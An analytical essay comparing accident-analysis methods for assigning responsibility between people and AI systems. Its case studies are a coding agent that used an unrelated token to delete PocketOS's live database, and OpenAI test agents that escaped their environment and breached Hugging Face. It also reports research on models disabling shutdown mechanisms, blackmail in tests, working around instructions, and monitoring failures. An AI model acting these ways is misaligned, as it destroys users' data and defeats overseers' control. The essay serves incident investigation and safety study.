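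For the Tempe crash, an analyst who thinks an attentive driver would certainly have stopped would set p at 1 and give Vasquez and the software 0.5 each. An analyst who agrees with Green that very few drivers would have avoided Herzberg might set p at 0.1, which gives Vasquez 0.05. Vasquez's score therefore depends heavily on a disputed probability, and the calculation does not resolve that dispute. The calculation also leaves out Uber, and if the analyst adds it as a third party that could have prevented the crash and keeps p at 1, Vasquez's score falls from 0.5 to about 0.33.

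### The human share over many decisions

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, wanted a measure that designers could use before anything went wrong. They objected in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) that the 1/(k + 1) score applies only to a known set of actions, whereas a designer needs an average over future events. They based their measure on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome.

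When the human makes the final decision, the formula is:

Human share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Here X is the human's decision and Y is the AI's recommendation. H(X) is the total uncertainty about the decision, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty left once the recommendation is known. The share is 0 if the recommendation fully determines the decision and 1 if the decision does not depend on it.

Suppose an AI says yes and no equally often, and the human follows it 95 per cent of the time, departing from a yes as often as from a no. The human's decisions are then also evenly split, so H(X) is 1 bit. The uncertainty left is:

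H(X | Y) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

The human's share is therefore about 0.29. If the human follows the AI 99 per cent of the time, it drops to about 0.08.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon system whose operator can always overrule it. If the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and both have the same priorities, a rational operator's share is below 20 per cent. The share can be the same whether the operator must authorise each attack or can only veto it. Douer and Meyer suggest using the measure to expose cases where a person is formally responsible for outcomes they hardly affect. *What's my role?* (2024) calls such a person a "liability sink", a term close to Elish's "moral crumple zone".

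A low share is a reason to examine the supervisor's job, but like a high approval rate, it doesn't show that she is careless. A high share doesn't prove good oversight either, since a supervisor who decided by tossing a coin would have a share of 1.

The simple formula also fails for many approval jobs. If an agent sends the clerk only payments it recommends, knowing its recommendation removes no uncertainty about her decision, so the formula gives her a share of 1 even if she has rejected only one payment in a thousand. The analyst would have to use the general version of the formula, which also accounts for the information the agent collected. Both versions assume that behaviour is stable over time, which is doubtful if the clerk is becoming complacent.

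### Scoring a single decision

The average share cannot be calculated for one accident, so Douer and Meyer (2023) added two measures for single events in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. The other compares the expected value of the human's action with that of the best available option, given what the human knew.

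In one invented example, a system classifies an item as a "signal", which implies a 72 per cent chance that it is one. The operator's own observation suggests a chance of only 1 per cent. Combining the two correctly gives 8 per cent, so she rejects the item, but it turns out to be a signal. She supplied 79 per cent of the information, yet her decision was fully reasonable because a bad result was unlikely.

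For the clerk, the first measure would be 0 because everything in her window came from the agent, and that score points to a flaw in the design of oversight. The second measure is less dependable because it changes with the units the analyst uses for value. An option worth one dollar less than the best scores 0.37 if the analyst works in dollars and almost 0 in cents.

### Do people know their own share?

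Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the average measure on 60 students in a simulated factory. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with a red or green light as advice. The researchers varied how easy the rectangles were to tell apart and how accurate the light was. They compared each group's share with that of a person who used the advice perfectly.

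| Student's own accuracy | Accuracy of the light | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The less accurate students relied too little on the accurate light and would have done better by obeying it. A second experiment with 30 students gave a similar result, 43 per cent compared with the predicted 12 per cent.

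Douer and Meyer concluded that the students judged their own contributions "quite accurately". Across six group averages, the students' ratings correlated at 0.94 with their measured shares. But the students answered on seven-point scales, so the result shows that they knew when they had contributed more or less, not that they could have named the percentage. Their ratings also depended more on how good the system seemed than on what they had contributed.

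An investigator, by contrast, is watching someone else's decisions. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), 30 students did the task while 30 others watched. The students doing the task rated their own responsibility at an average of 4.5 out of 7 with the poor system and 2.5 with the accurate one. The observers' ratings of those students' responsibility fell less, from 4.2 to 3.1. The researchers warn that managers may hold users responsible for bad results when the users were right to trust the system.

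In these experiments, unlike in the clerk's job, four items in ten were defective and the students learned after every decision whether they had been right. Someone who sees one error in a hundred and gets no feedback may well rely on the system too much instead of too little.

### Assigning errors by rule

More recently, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) built a standard of responsibility into the causal model in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*. They object that Shapley-based measures tend to blame whoever contributes most to a task. They consider an AI that decides alone when it is confident and asks a human when it is not. An error is avoidable if a human working without the AI would not have made it, and inevitable otherwise. The human is responsible only for inevitable errors in cases the AI referred to her. The AI and whoever designed the mechanism for asking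 are responsible for all other errors.

Qi and colleagues tried to calculate the supervisor's share on chest X-rays, with a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. There were 73 avoidable errors, 83 inevitable errors that the AI had not referred to the doctor, and 2 inevitable errors that it had. The "doctor" was therefore responsible for only the last 2 of the 158 errors. This result is not strong evidence against blaming supervisors, because it follows mostly from the rules for assigning responsibility. Asking the doctor would not have prevented the 83 unreferred errors, but Qi and colleagues assign them to the AI and the designer because they think an AI should always consider asking.

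The rules fit the clerk's case badly. The agent referred every payment to her, but if she would have paid the right amount working from the invoice alone, the rules count the error as avoidable and assign it to the agent and the designer of the referral mechanism, even though the mechanism worked. The framework assumes that a person who is asked will decide as well as she would have alone. Using an image classifier as the stand-in doctor could not test this assumption, because a classifier does not become complacent.

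Qi and colleagues also score the decision to use the AI. They compare the errors of the combined system with those of a human working alone, then reduce the difference to account for any savings. In the X-ray test, a standard accuracy score fell from 0.896 to 0.831 when the AI joined the "doctor". The company in the payment case could similarly compare its bad payments before and after it bought the agent, without deciding what the clerk should have noticed.

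## What does each method find when a coding agent deletes a company's data?

Calculating causal shares requires a list of the parties who could have prevented the harm, and in a real agent incident that list can be long. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

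### From a login problem to an empty database

The company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers do not use. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details were wrong for the service it was trying to reach, and set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume on Railway. To do so, it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets one program give commands to another, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but anyone holding it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the live data was gone, along with the backups that Railway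 stored in the same volume.

Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that once Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, were in touch, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Leib says Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, but Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, says he announced it on Monday.

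Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the same command and token. Abdelwahab adds that customers who delete a volume through Railway's dashboard have 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent's command took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that command. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its report includes no reply from either.

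### Points in dispute

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation or environment, so every token was "effectively root", with full powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that Crane's had the widest reach available. He conceded that the token-creation page did not make the choice obvious. But the narrower tokens he describes do not restrict which operations a token can perform within its workspace or project. If the domains belonged to the live service, as seems likely, even a narrower token might have been able to delete the live data. Railway's only option with finer permissions was meant for outside apps.

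The accounts also disagree about the backups. Crane thought they were gone and quoted Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable on the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), apparently summarizing this incident, states that the backups could not be recovered, but Railway did recover the data.

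Neither Crane nor Railway states whether anyone was watching the agent, or whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. For an inquiry into oversight, this is the most important gap. *AI agents behaving badly*, published by ICAEW, a body of chartered accountants, says Crane was monitoring the agent but could do nothing, though his post does not mention this. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* says the developer gave the model access to the live system, but in Crane's account nobody gave it access, because the agent found the token itself.

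Some details come only from the agent's reply when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. In *Blameless Postmortem*, Rebholz reports that staging and production shared a volume ID, based on the agent's statement that it had not checked whether they did. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such a reply is a poor guide to what happened, because it is text generated from patterns and from the conversation.

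### Root-cause analysis: where to stop

The analyses below are illustrations, put together from these public accounts to compare the methods. No investigator of the incident carried them out.

Asking "why?" three times produces a short chain of causes. PocketOS lost its data because the agent deleted the volume. The agent could do so because it had a powerful token, and it had the token because Crane had left it in a file. An analyst who stops there will recommend keeping tokens out of files, and perhaps a reminder to staff. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticised both Railway's tokens and Crane's decision to store one in his code, but one reader stopped even sooner, commenting on the site with a one-line "root cause analysis" that consisted of an insult to Crane.

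Another short causal chain ends at the agent. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the intergovernmental body's incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". If that decision is the cause, the remedy is a better model or stricter rules, but Crane was already paying for the flagship model and had written explicit rules for it.

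An analyst following RCA2 also needs a cause for Crane's error. Crane and Railway both attribute it to the page where he made the token, which did not show how much power the token had. Asking why the page didn't show this will lead the analyst to an assumption Railway made. Abdelwahab explains that engineers' scripts had always relied on the API to carry out any authenticated command at once, and that Railway built it on assumptions that AI agents are now stretching. The long chain therefore runs from a token in a file to a design made for a different kind of user. The analyst will find the missing delay only by starting a second chain, which asks why one command was enough to delete the data.

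Two published lists go nearly as far. Rebholz names five problems: the agent could access secrets, the token had too much power, nobody had to confirm the deletion, the backups were stored alongside the data, and the environments shared an ID. *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* (Priebe, 2026), a lawyer's commentary, names three problems with Railway's design and a fourth, the lack of human approval. Priebe suggests the fourth may have come from "over-reliance or hubris" in whoever set up Cursor, but gives no evidence about how that person set it up, or why.

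Rasmussen expected investigators to stop at causes they know how to fix, and these remedies fit that prediction. Rebholz's company sells controls on what agents may do, and he recommends such controls over the endless work of fixing every misconfiguration. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* blames tools "stitched together with no unified control plane" and ends with an advertisement for one. Either remedy may be right, but neither Rebholz nor ServiceNow had much reason to investigate further and consider what the user could see.

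### Swiss cheese: counting the layers that were really there

On paper PocketOS had eight layers of defence.

| Layer | What it depended on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's built-in rules | The model following written instructions | Failed |
| PocketOS's own rules for the agent | The model following written instructions | Failed |
| Approval by the user | Cursor's settings and the user's attention | Unknown |
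| Separation of staging from production | The reach of any token the agent could find | Failed |
| Limits on the token | A choice on Railway's token page | Failed |
| Delay before deletion | Whether the command came through the dashboard | Absent |
| Backups in the volume | The survival of the volume | Unavailable to PocketOS |
| Off-site disaster backups | Railway's staff | Worked, after more than 30 hours |

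Few of these were independent. Crane wrote that Cursor's rules and his own "failed simultaneously", but the same model was reading both. A single error could make it break both sets, so the second may have added little protection.

The token opened two more holes, because it worked on the live system and allowed any operation there. The command then deleted both the data and the ordinary backups. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) likewise describes a layered failure, in which the agent could access a token with broad permissions and Railway stored the data and its backups where one command could delete both. Only the off-site copies seem to have been out of the agent's reach, and Crane did not know he could count on them.

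Some newer safeguards need the same test. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* announces a setting that runs commands on an approved list, tries to confine others to a sandbox (an isolated environment), and sends the rest to a language model that decides whether to allow them. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends this setting for most people. The second model adds independent protection only to the extent that it doesn't misjudge the same commands as the agent, and it works partly from the same instructions. A tool can also stop asking for a person's approval without that person knowing. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a forum post, a user complains that the tool kept switching from a stricter setting to Auto-review, and that an unapproved command deleted a database. This is one user's report, but an investigator should check which setting was in force, not only which one the user chose.

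Holes like these can stay open for a long time before anyone is hurt. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off approvals because the requests interrupted their work. Their machines held credentials for the live database. Two of their agents deleted tables from live systems, but the tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them. The organisation therefore treated the deletions as normal work and recorded no security incident, even though they had exposed what Reason calls a latent condition.

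HFACS is an awkward fit for PocketOS. Its lowest level is for human acts, so the agent's deletion cannot go there. The clearest entry at that level is Crane's storing of the token, a decision error if he did not know what it could do. Railway's token page and instant deletion would go under technological environment, and PocketOS's dependence on one company's backups under operational process. In a company this small, though, the founder may be operator, manager and senior management in one, so an analyst who works up the levels may keep returning to Crane. HFACS has no level for Railway, Cursor and Anthropic unless the analyst adds the ATSB's category of outside influences.

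### AcciMap: six actors, and the arrows between them

AcciMap includes the outside companies in the analysis. The AI Incident Database's entry for this case lists Crane as a deployer and Anthropic as a developer, but the analyst needs to consider more companies than these two.

| Level | Actor | Decision or condition | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Regulator | Neither Crane nor Railway cites any rule on destructive commands | Consider requiring hosting companies to allow time to undo a deletion |
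| Companies | Anthropic (model developer) | Its model deleted data despite written rules | Test models on blocked tasks where a powerful token is within reach |
| Companies | Cursor (tool maker) | Its tool let the command through | Hold commands that delete data until a person approves |
| Companies | Railway (hosting company) | It deleted data at once, kept backups in the volume and had an unclear token page | Delay deletions, separate the backups, offer tokens limited by operation |
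| Companies | PocketOS (employer) | Its newest usable backup was three months old | Keep a recent copy with another company |
| Staff | User | The agent could read a file containing the token | Keep tokens in a protected store |

The three suppliers are beside PocketOS rather than above it because none of them manages its staff. The user and the employer have separate rows, though Crane may have been both.

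Rasmussen's account of the Zeebrugge ferry accident, in which each party made a sensible decision without seeing the whole situation, fits this map well. Railway kept instant deletion in its API because customers' scripts relied on it. Keeping a token in a file is convenient for someone who thinks the token only manages domains. ServiceNow similarly observes that each tool depended on someone else to catch mistakes.

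The arrows need more care than the boxes because HPOG's rule requires each one to pass the but-for test. An arrow from Railway's token page to the powerful token passes, based on what both sides have written. Railway promoted a service for connecting AI agents the day before the deletion, and Crane's post suggests another arrow from that promotion. This arrow fails because the agent did not use the service. PocketOS might have been safer with the service, since Abdelwahab says it gives agents short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools and leaves no token on the user's machine.

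An arrow from Cursor's advertising is harder to judge. Crane quotes documentation describing guardrails that "can stop" commands that might destroy live systems, and he told Leib "I thought we were protected". But he attributes the stored token to not knowing what it could do, rather than to trusting Cursor. The advertising may have affected how closely he watched the agent, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

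### CAST: what the user could see, and when

An analyst using CAST would start from a safety constraint, such as "no command may destroy live data unless an authorised person has chosen to destroy it". Three controllers could have enforced it.

| Controller | Controlled | Commands | Feedback | Apparent belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Agent | Task, written rules, approval setting, stop | The agent's messages and any requests for approval | The token only managed domains, and the rules would hold |
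| Agent | Railway's API | Anything the token allowed | Error messages and the API's replies | The volume belonged to staging (by the agent's later statement) |
| Railway's API | Volume and backups | Delete at once | A valid token | A valid token meant an intended command |

The clearest flaw is in the last row. Railway's software worked as its designers intended, but it had no information about whether a person wanted the deletion.

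To complete the first row, the analyst has to find out what the user saw before the command ran, which depends on the approval setting. *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, a thread on Cursor's forum from around that time, lists three settings:

- "Ask Every Time" makes the agent wait for approval of each command. The user would have seen the word "volumeDelete" and a volume ID beginning 3d2c42fb, but nothing in the command showed that the volume held live data, or that the backups would go too. An alert user would probably have refused, since nobody had asked for a deletion. A user who had approved fifty harmless commands that afternoon, and believed the agent was working in staging, might well have agreed.
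- "Run in Sandbox" lets commands run without approval in an isolated environment. Cursor later described its sandbox as restricting network access, which might have blocked the call to Railway.
- "Run Everything" gives the user no request to answer. Someone would have had to be watching, notice that the agent had picked up a token, and stop it before it sent the command.

The nine seconds reported in headlines matter less than the time before them, when the agent was searching for a token and could still have been stopped. Crane calls the deletion a "9-second API call", so the nine seconds seem to start when the agent sent the command, and by then Railway offered no way to recall it. Nobody has published how long the search took, and it may have raised no alarm. According to Cursor's later documentation, the agent can by default read files outside the user's project without approval.

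CAST also has the analyst examine what happened after the deletion. Crane saw no backups on the dashboard, and according to the documentation they were gone. He alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes, but 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible, so he put customers back on three-month-old data. The eventual restoration took half an hour. Much of the disruption to rental firms therefore came from missing feedback and poor coordination after the deletion. An analyst who works backwards from the empty database could easily overlook these causes.

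The same step finds facts that count against the user. Railway's documentation warned about the backups, and someone at PocketOS could have read it. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes a comparison with a driver who pays for airbags that turn out not to exist. The comparison fits Cursor's guardrails better than Railway's backups, because Railway had documented the backups' weakness.

### The results side by side

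The table records what an analyst would probably write after following each procedure as far as it requires and no further.

| | Root cause, short chain | Root cause, long chain | Swiss cheese and HFACS | AcciMap | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause named first | Crane left a token in a file | Crane left a token in a file | Crane's decision to store the token | None; several companies' decisions | Railway's API deleted live data without checking that anyone wanted it |
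| Place of the user | Root cause | First link in a chain | The clearest unsafe act | One actor of six | A controller with wrong beliefs and perhaps no chance to act |
| Flaws in knowledge | None | Token's power unclear | Token's power unclear | Token's power unclear | Token's power unclear; user wrong about the backups and the rules |
| Flaws in observation | None | None | None | None | Command did not identify live data; dashboard hid the surviving backups |
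| Flaws in control | None | Token design gave too much power | Written rules not enforced; token too powerful | Written rules not enforced; token too powerful | Written rules not enforced; token too powerful |
| Flaws in timely intervention | None | None without a second chain | No delay before deletion | No delay before deletion | No delay; perhaps no request for approval; slow route to recovery |
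| Main remedies | Keep tokens out of files | Clearer token page | Independent layers, such as a delay and separate backups | Changes at each company, perhaps a regulation | Approval requests that show what a command will destroy; a delay; a quick way to reach Railway |

The largest difference is in the observation row, and it affects the remedy. Priebe recommends human approval before any irreversible command, and an analyst could reach the same recommendation with HFACS or AcciMap. But if the approval request showed only the agent's command, the approver would be in much the same position as the clerk whose window left out the amount.

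The short chain has the weakest remedy, because an agent that searches for tokens may find another one. Railway's delay would have worked regardless of who sent the command or why. Abdelwahab announced the delay within days in a blog post, without mentioning any formal method of analysis.

That speed supports the objection that a careful analyst could reach every finding in the table with any method, or with none. Crane covered most of the CAST column without a method, writing little more than a day after the deletion. He complained that no message had warned that the volume contained production data. He called for approvals that an agent could not complete by itself, tokens limited by operation, backups stored elsewhere, published commitments on recovery, and safeguards that do not depend on a model obeying its instructions. Underwood and Waterson's results for the Grayrigg derailment also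 support the objection. The table cannot refute it, because every column draws on the same facts. An analyst who notices through CAST that the command did not identify the volume can record the same finding under technological environment in HFACS.

Crane's post covers Railway and Cursor thoroughly but includes almost nothing about oversight at PocketOS. It omits the approval setting, who started the task, and whether that person was watching. Most of the commentators skipped these questions or assumed an answer. An analyst can finish a root-cause chain or an AcciMap without those facts, but a CAST without them has a visible gap in the user's row. The evidence probably exists, because Crane showed ServiceNow the session log on his screen.

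The answer could change the user's role in every column. If Cursor asked for approval and someone clicked through, investigators would need to find out what the request displayed and how many others had come before it. If someone had switched the requests off, investigators would need to find out whether they had become so disruptive that most people doing that job would have done the same.

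## What must be added when the AI chose its own course of action?

An analyst should be able to tell from PocketOS's session log whether anyone approved the deletion, but may not be able to tell why the agent deleted a volume when nobody had asked it to. The older methods help little with that question. HFACS doesn't include an AI agent's actions among its unsafe acts. An analyst using CAST can ask the clerk why she approved the $480,000 payment, but an agent's explanation of its own actions is unreliable, and no written requirement covers what it learned in training.

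### The agent in the operator's place

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for this gap. They cite HFACS as an example from aviation, and they too treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes, which they divide into three kinds:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools and users.
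- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use, such as a vague task, a tool with too many powers or a misleading web page.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. They come last before the harm and result from the other two kinds. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible flaws in behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

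The table applies the framework to the invented payment case, with one possible set of causes.

| Kind of factor | In the payment case | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training included few smudged invoices; the scaffolding did not compare the amount with the purchase order | System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual | The scan was smudged; the agent could prepare a payment of any size | User's prompt, the invoice, the tools' permissions and error messages |
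| Cognitive | The agent missed the decimal point (a failure of observation) | Reasoning traces, outputs and actions, timestamps |

Reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, are the text a model generates as it works towards an answer. They are relevant to all three kinds of factor, though they do not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to include the exact version of the model, a description of its tools and, where possible, a redacted log. Developers would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request. Logs can be deleted quickly. In 2025, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage.

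Without such records, an analyst may be unable to say what kind of error an agent made. Ezell and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. From public information, they could not tell whether Copilot mistook the email's hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

This framework puts the agent in the position HFACS gave the erring operator, and treats the developer's choices and the circumstances as factors that contributed to the agent's error. That discourages an analyst from stopping at "the agent made a mistake". But the detailed list of factors has no category for a person who watches the agent or approves its actions. People appear mainly as raters who gave bad feedback in training, users who wrote unclear instructions, or attackers.

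An analyst could record the missing amount in the clerk's window as a fault in the scaffolding, and the log of what the software sent to her screen would be good evidence for it. The framework has no obvious place for her three hundred payments a day or her lack of authority to slow the queue. She was the only party at the lowest level in HFACS, but this framework does not include her at all. That spares her the blame, but it also lets an analyst complete the framework without learning that her job was impossible. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete. The simplest fix is probably to use their framework for the agent's row in a CAST analysis and keep CAST's own questions for the supervisor's row.

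### Confusion or intent

Ezell and colleagues' category of decision-making errors covers both an agent that misunderstood its instructions and one that prioritised the wrong goal. Investigators need to tell such cases apart, a task some researchers call model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about this new field, classes a bad action as a mistake if the AI caused harm without realising it, and as misalignment if the AI knowingly violated the user's intent.

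The AI's reason for acting can determine whether a human approval step is worth adding. In the post's example, a model deletes the code used to monitor it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make a program run faster, the company could use a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it would get around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive controls.

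The same choice arises at PocketOS. If the agent believed the volume belonged to the test environment, as it later stated, a request that identified the live data would probably have led the user to refuse. If it knew the data was live, the user could not safely rely on anything the agent wrote in the request, and Railway would have to supply the description. The distinction also matters for judging the supervisor, because someone an agent deliberately misleads has less chance of catching the error than someone who receives an honest but mistaken request.

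Investigators start by reading the reasoning traces for possible explanations, then rerun the incident with one thing changed. In a small case described in the post, errors already in the code stopped a model called Kimi K2 Thinking from finishing a simple coding task. In 13 per cent of runs it worked around the block, against its instructions. It did this less often when the researchers reduced the number of errors, which suggested that it was avoiding work. When they described the situation as someone else's, it never advised leaving the errors alone, so it had not simply misunderstood. They then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not choose a narrower review more often after cheating, and they found no substantial evidence that it was hiding anything. They concluded that the model was lazy but not demonstrably misaligned, and warned that it might have recognised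 the last step as a test.

The two definitions are hard to apply, as Kimi's shortcut shows. The shortcut was deliberate, but the researchers could not establish that the model knew its developer would object.

The post also lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow shutdown. They stopped once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. Other cases are only partly reassuring. In one test, removing an instruction about Claude Opus 4.1's goals cut its blackmail rate from 86 to 18 per cent. The ten cases were chosen to make a point, so they do not show how often alarming behaviour is innocent, but they are a good reason not to infer intent from a bad action alone.

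A rerun requires at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were. These may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, which will have changed since. PocketOS's agent used such a service when it sent its command to Railway.

### Which agent failed?

Some researchers have tried to automate the search for which of several agents caused a shared task to fail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify the agent at fault and the decisive step from the logs of failed tasks. The decisive step is the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best method identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time. Newer models would probably do better.

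A more accurate method would still miss failures of oversight, because the candidates are all agents. Adding the clerk as a candidate would change little, since the rule selects the earliest error and she acted after the agent. The designer's omission came before the agent's error, but it is not a step in the log, so a method that reads only the log could not select it.

### What people at OpenAI knew

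In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability went beyond their authorised environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The human side of the incident had begun weeks earlier. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and, for 17 July, on Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

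| Date | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | One team noticed unauthorised communication between agents and unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service; staff took it offline and made repairs |
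| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems; nobody at OpenAI knew |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to its own agents |

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the on-call staff had a warning but let the test continue. An analyst using CAST would have to explain why this seemed reasonable to them, whereas an inquiry looking for a culprit could easily stop at the staff. Because the agents were taking a hacking test, the staff may have thought signs of hacking meant the test was working as planned. The analyst would also have to find out whether the staff knew what another team had seen in May, because a first alert seems much less serious than a second.

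The responders' authority matters too. OpenAI writes that they "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, which leaves it unclear who made the decision and whether a worried responder could have halted the test alone. Someone who can only advise a halt may hesitate to do so on weak evidence, particularly if stopping would waste an expensive run.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' communication channel or understand its significance. The May team and the June responders had both seen signs of the channel. The missing feedback was therefore inside the company. A control structure would show the leaders above both teams, with no arrow carrying either team's findings to them.

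The restart fits Rasmussen's account of stop rules well. Responders found a security weakness, a familiar kind of cause with a familiar cure, so they fixed it and the tests resumed. The fix did not address the agents' tendency to look for other ways out, and they found one within about a day. Whoever approved the restart was closer in time to the harm than the on-call staff, and so is a better candidate for the last human. But blaming that person would make little sense without knowing what anyone had told them.

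OpenAI also monitored these tests less than its products. It had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, and it concluded afterwards that its production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. Measuring what a model can do is a reason to remove safeguards that block it, but isn't obviously a reason to remove a monitor that only alerts staff, since the agent can carry on while people decide what to do.

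OpenAI has since increased its monitoring. CyberScoop reports a plan to alert staff to problems within 30 minutes, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring all internal uses involving tools. Staff did receive the alert of 27 June, and faster alerts will help only if the people who get them know what earlier alerts were about and can stop a test.

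*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) says the company missed several warning signs. OpenAI says that some early signals could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight makes the June alert look clearer than it was. It explains less about May, because the team did not need to know the outcome to see that the agents had no permission to use the internet.

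### METR's questions for an outside investigation

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a list of what an independent investigation of such an incident should establish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. One group of questions concerns the scope and character of the behaviour:

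- Which models took part, in what conditions, and with which safeguards active?
- How did the agents' reasoning develop during the incident?
- Did they try to deceive people, and did copies of a model work together?
- Would they have done something worse in other circumstances?

The other group concerns root causes:

- Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour?
- Did it appear suddenly or unexpectedly?
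- Would the developer's planned remedies reliably deal with the causes?

To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environment, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. A more thorough investigation would retrain a model without some of the data to see how its behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests doing narrower ones first so the public gets the basic facts sooner.

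Most of these questions are about the agent. An analyst would have to add questions about who received a warning, what information it contained and whether the recipients could stop the test, because The Decoder's summary includes none. An investigator might still learn a good deal about oversight by asking which safeguards were active and then interviewing the staff.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident was much smaller than METR's proposal. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI and had so many transcripts, about 1,300, that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, add that the three investigators had no access to the unreleased model behind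 95 per cent of the agents. They therefore could not use the central technique of model forensics, which is to rerun the incident with the model involved.

OpenAI also limited the outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May observation, and excluded its own investigation and planned remedies from their review. As a result, nearly everything the public knows about the human side comes from OpenAI. Jackson and Ford object that the company chose its investigators and what they saw, and a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called for access like the NTSB's. In OpenAI's defence, it invited outsiders in while its own inquiry was still under way and gave them more data when they asked. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and write that OpenAI redacted nothing important to those conclusions, except where they noted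 it.

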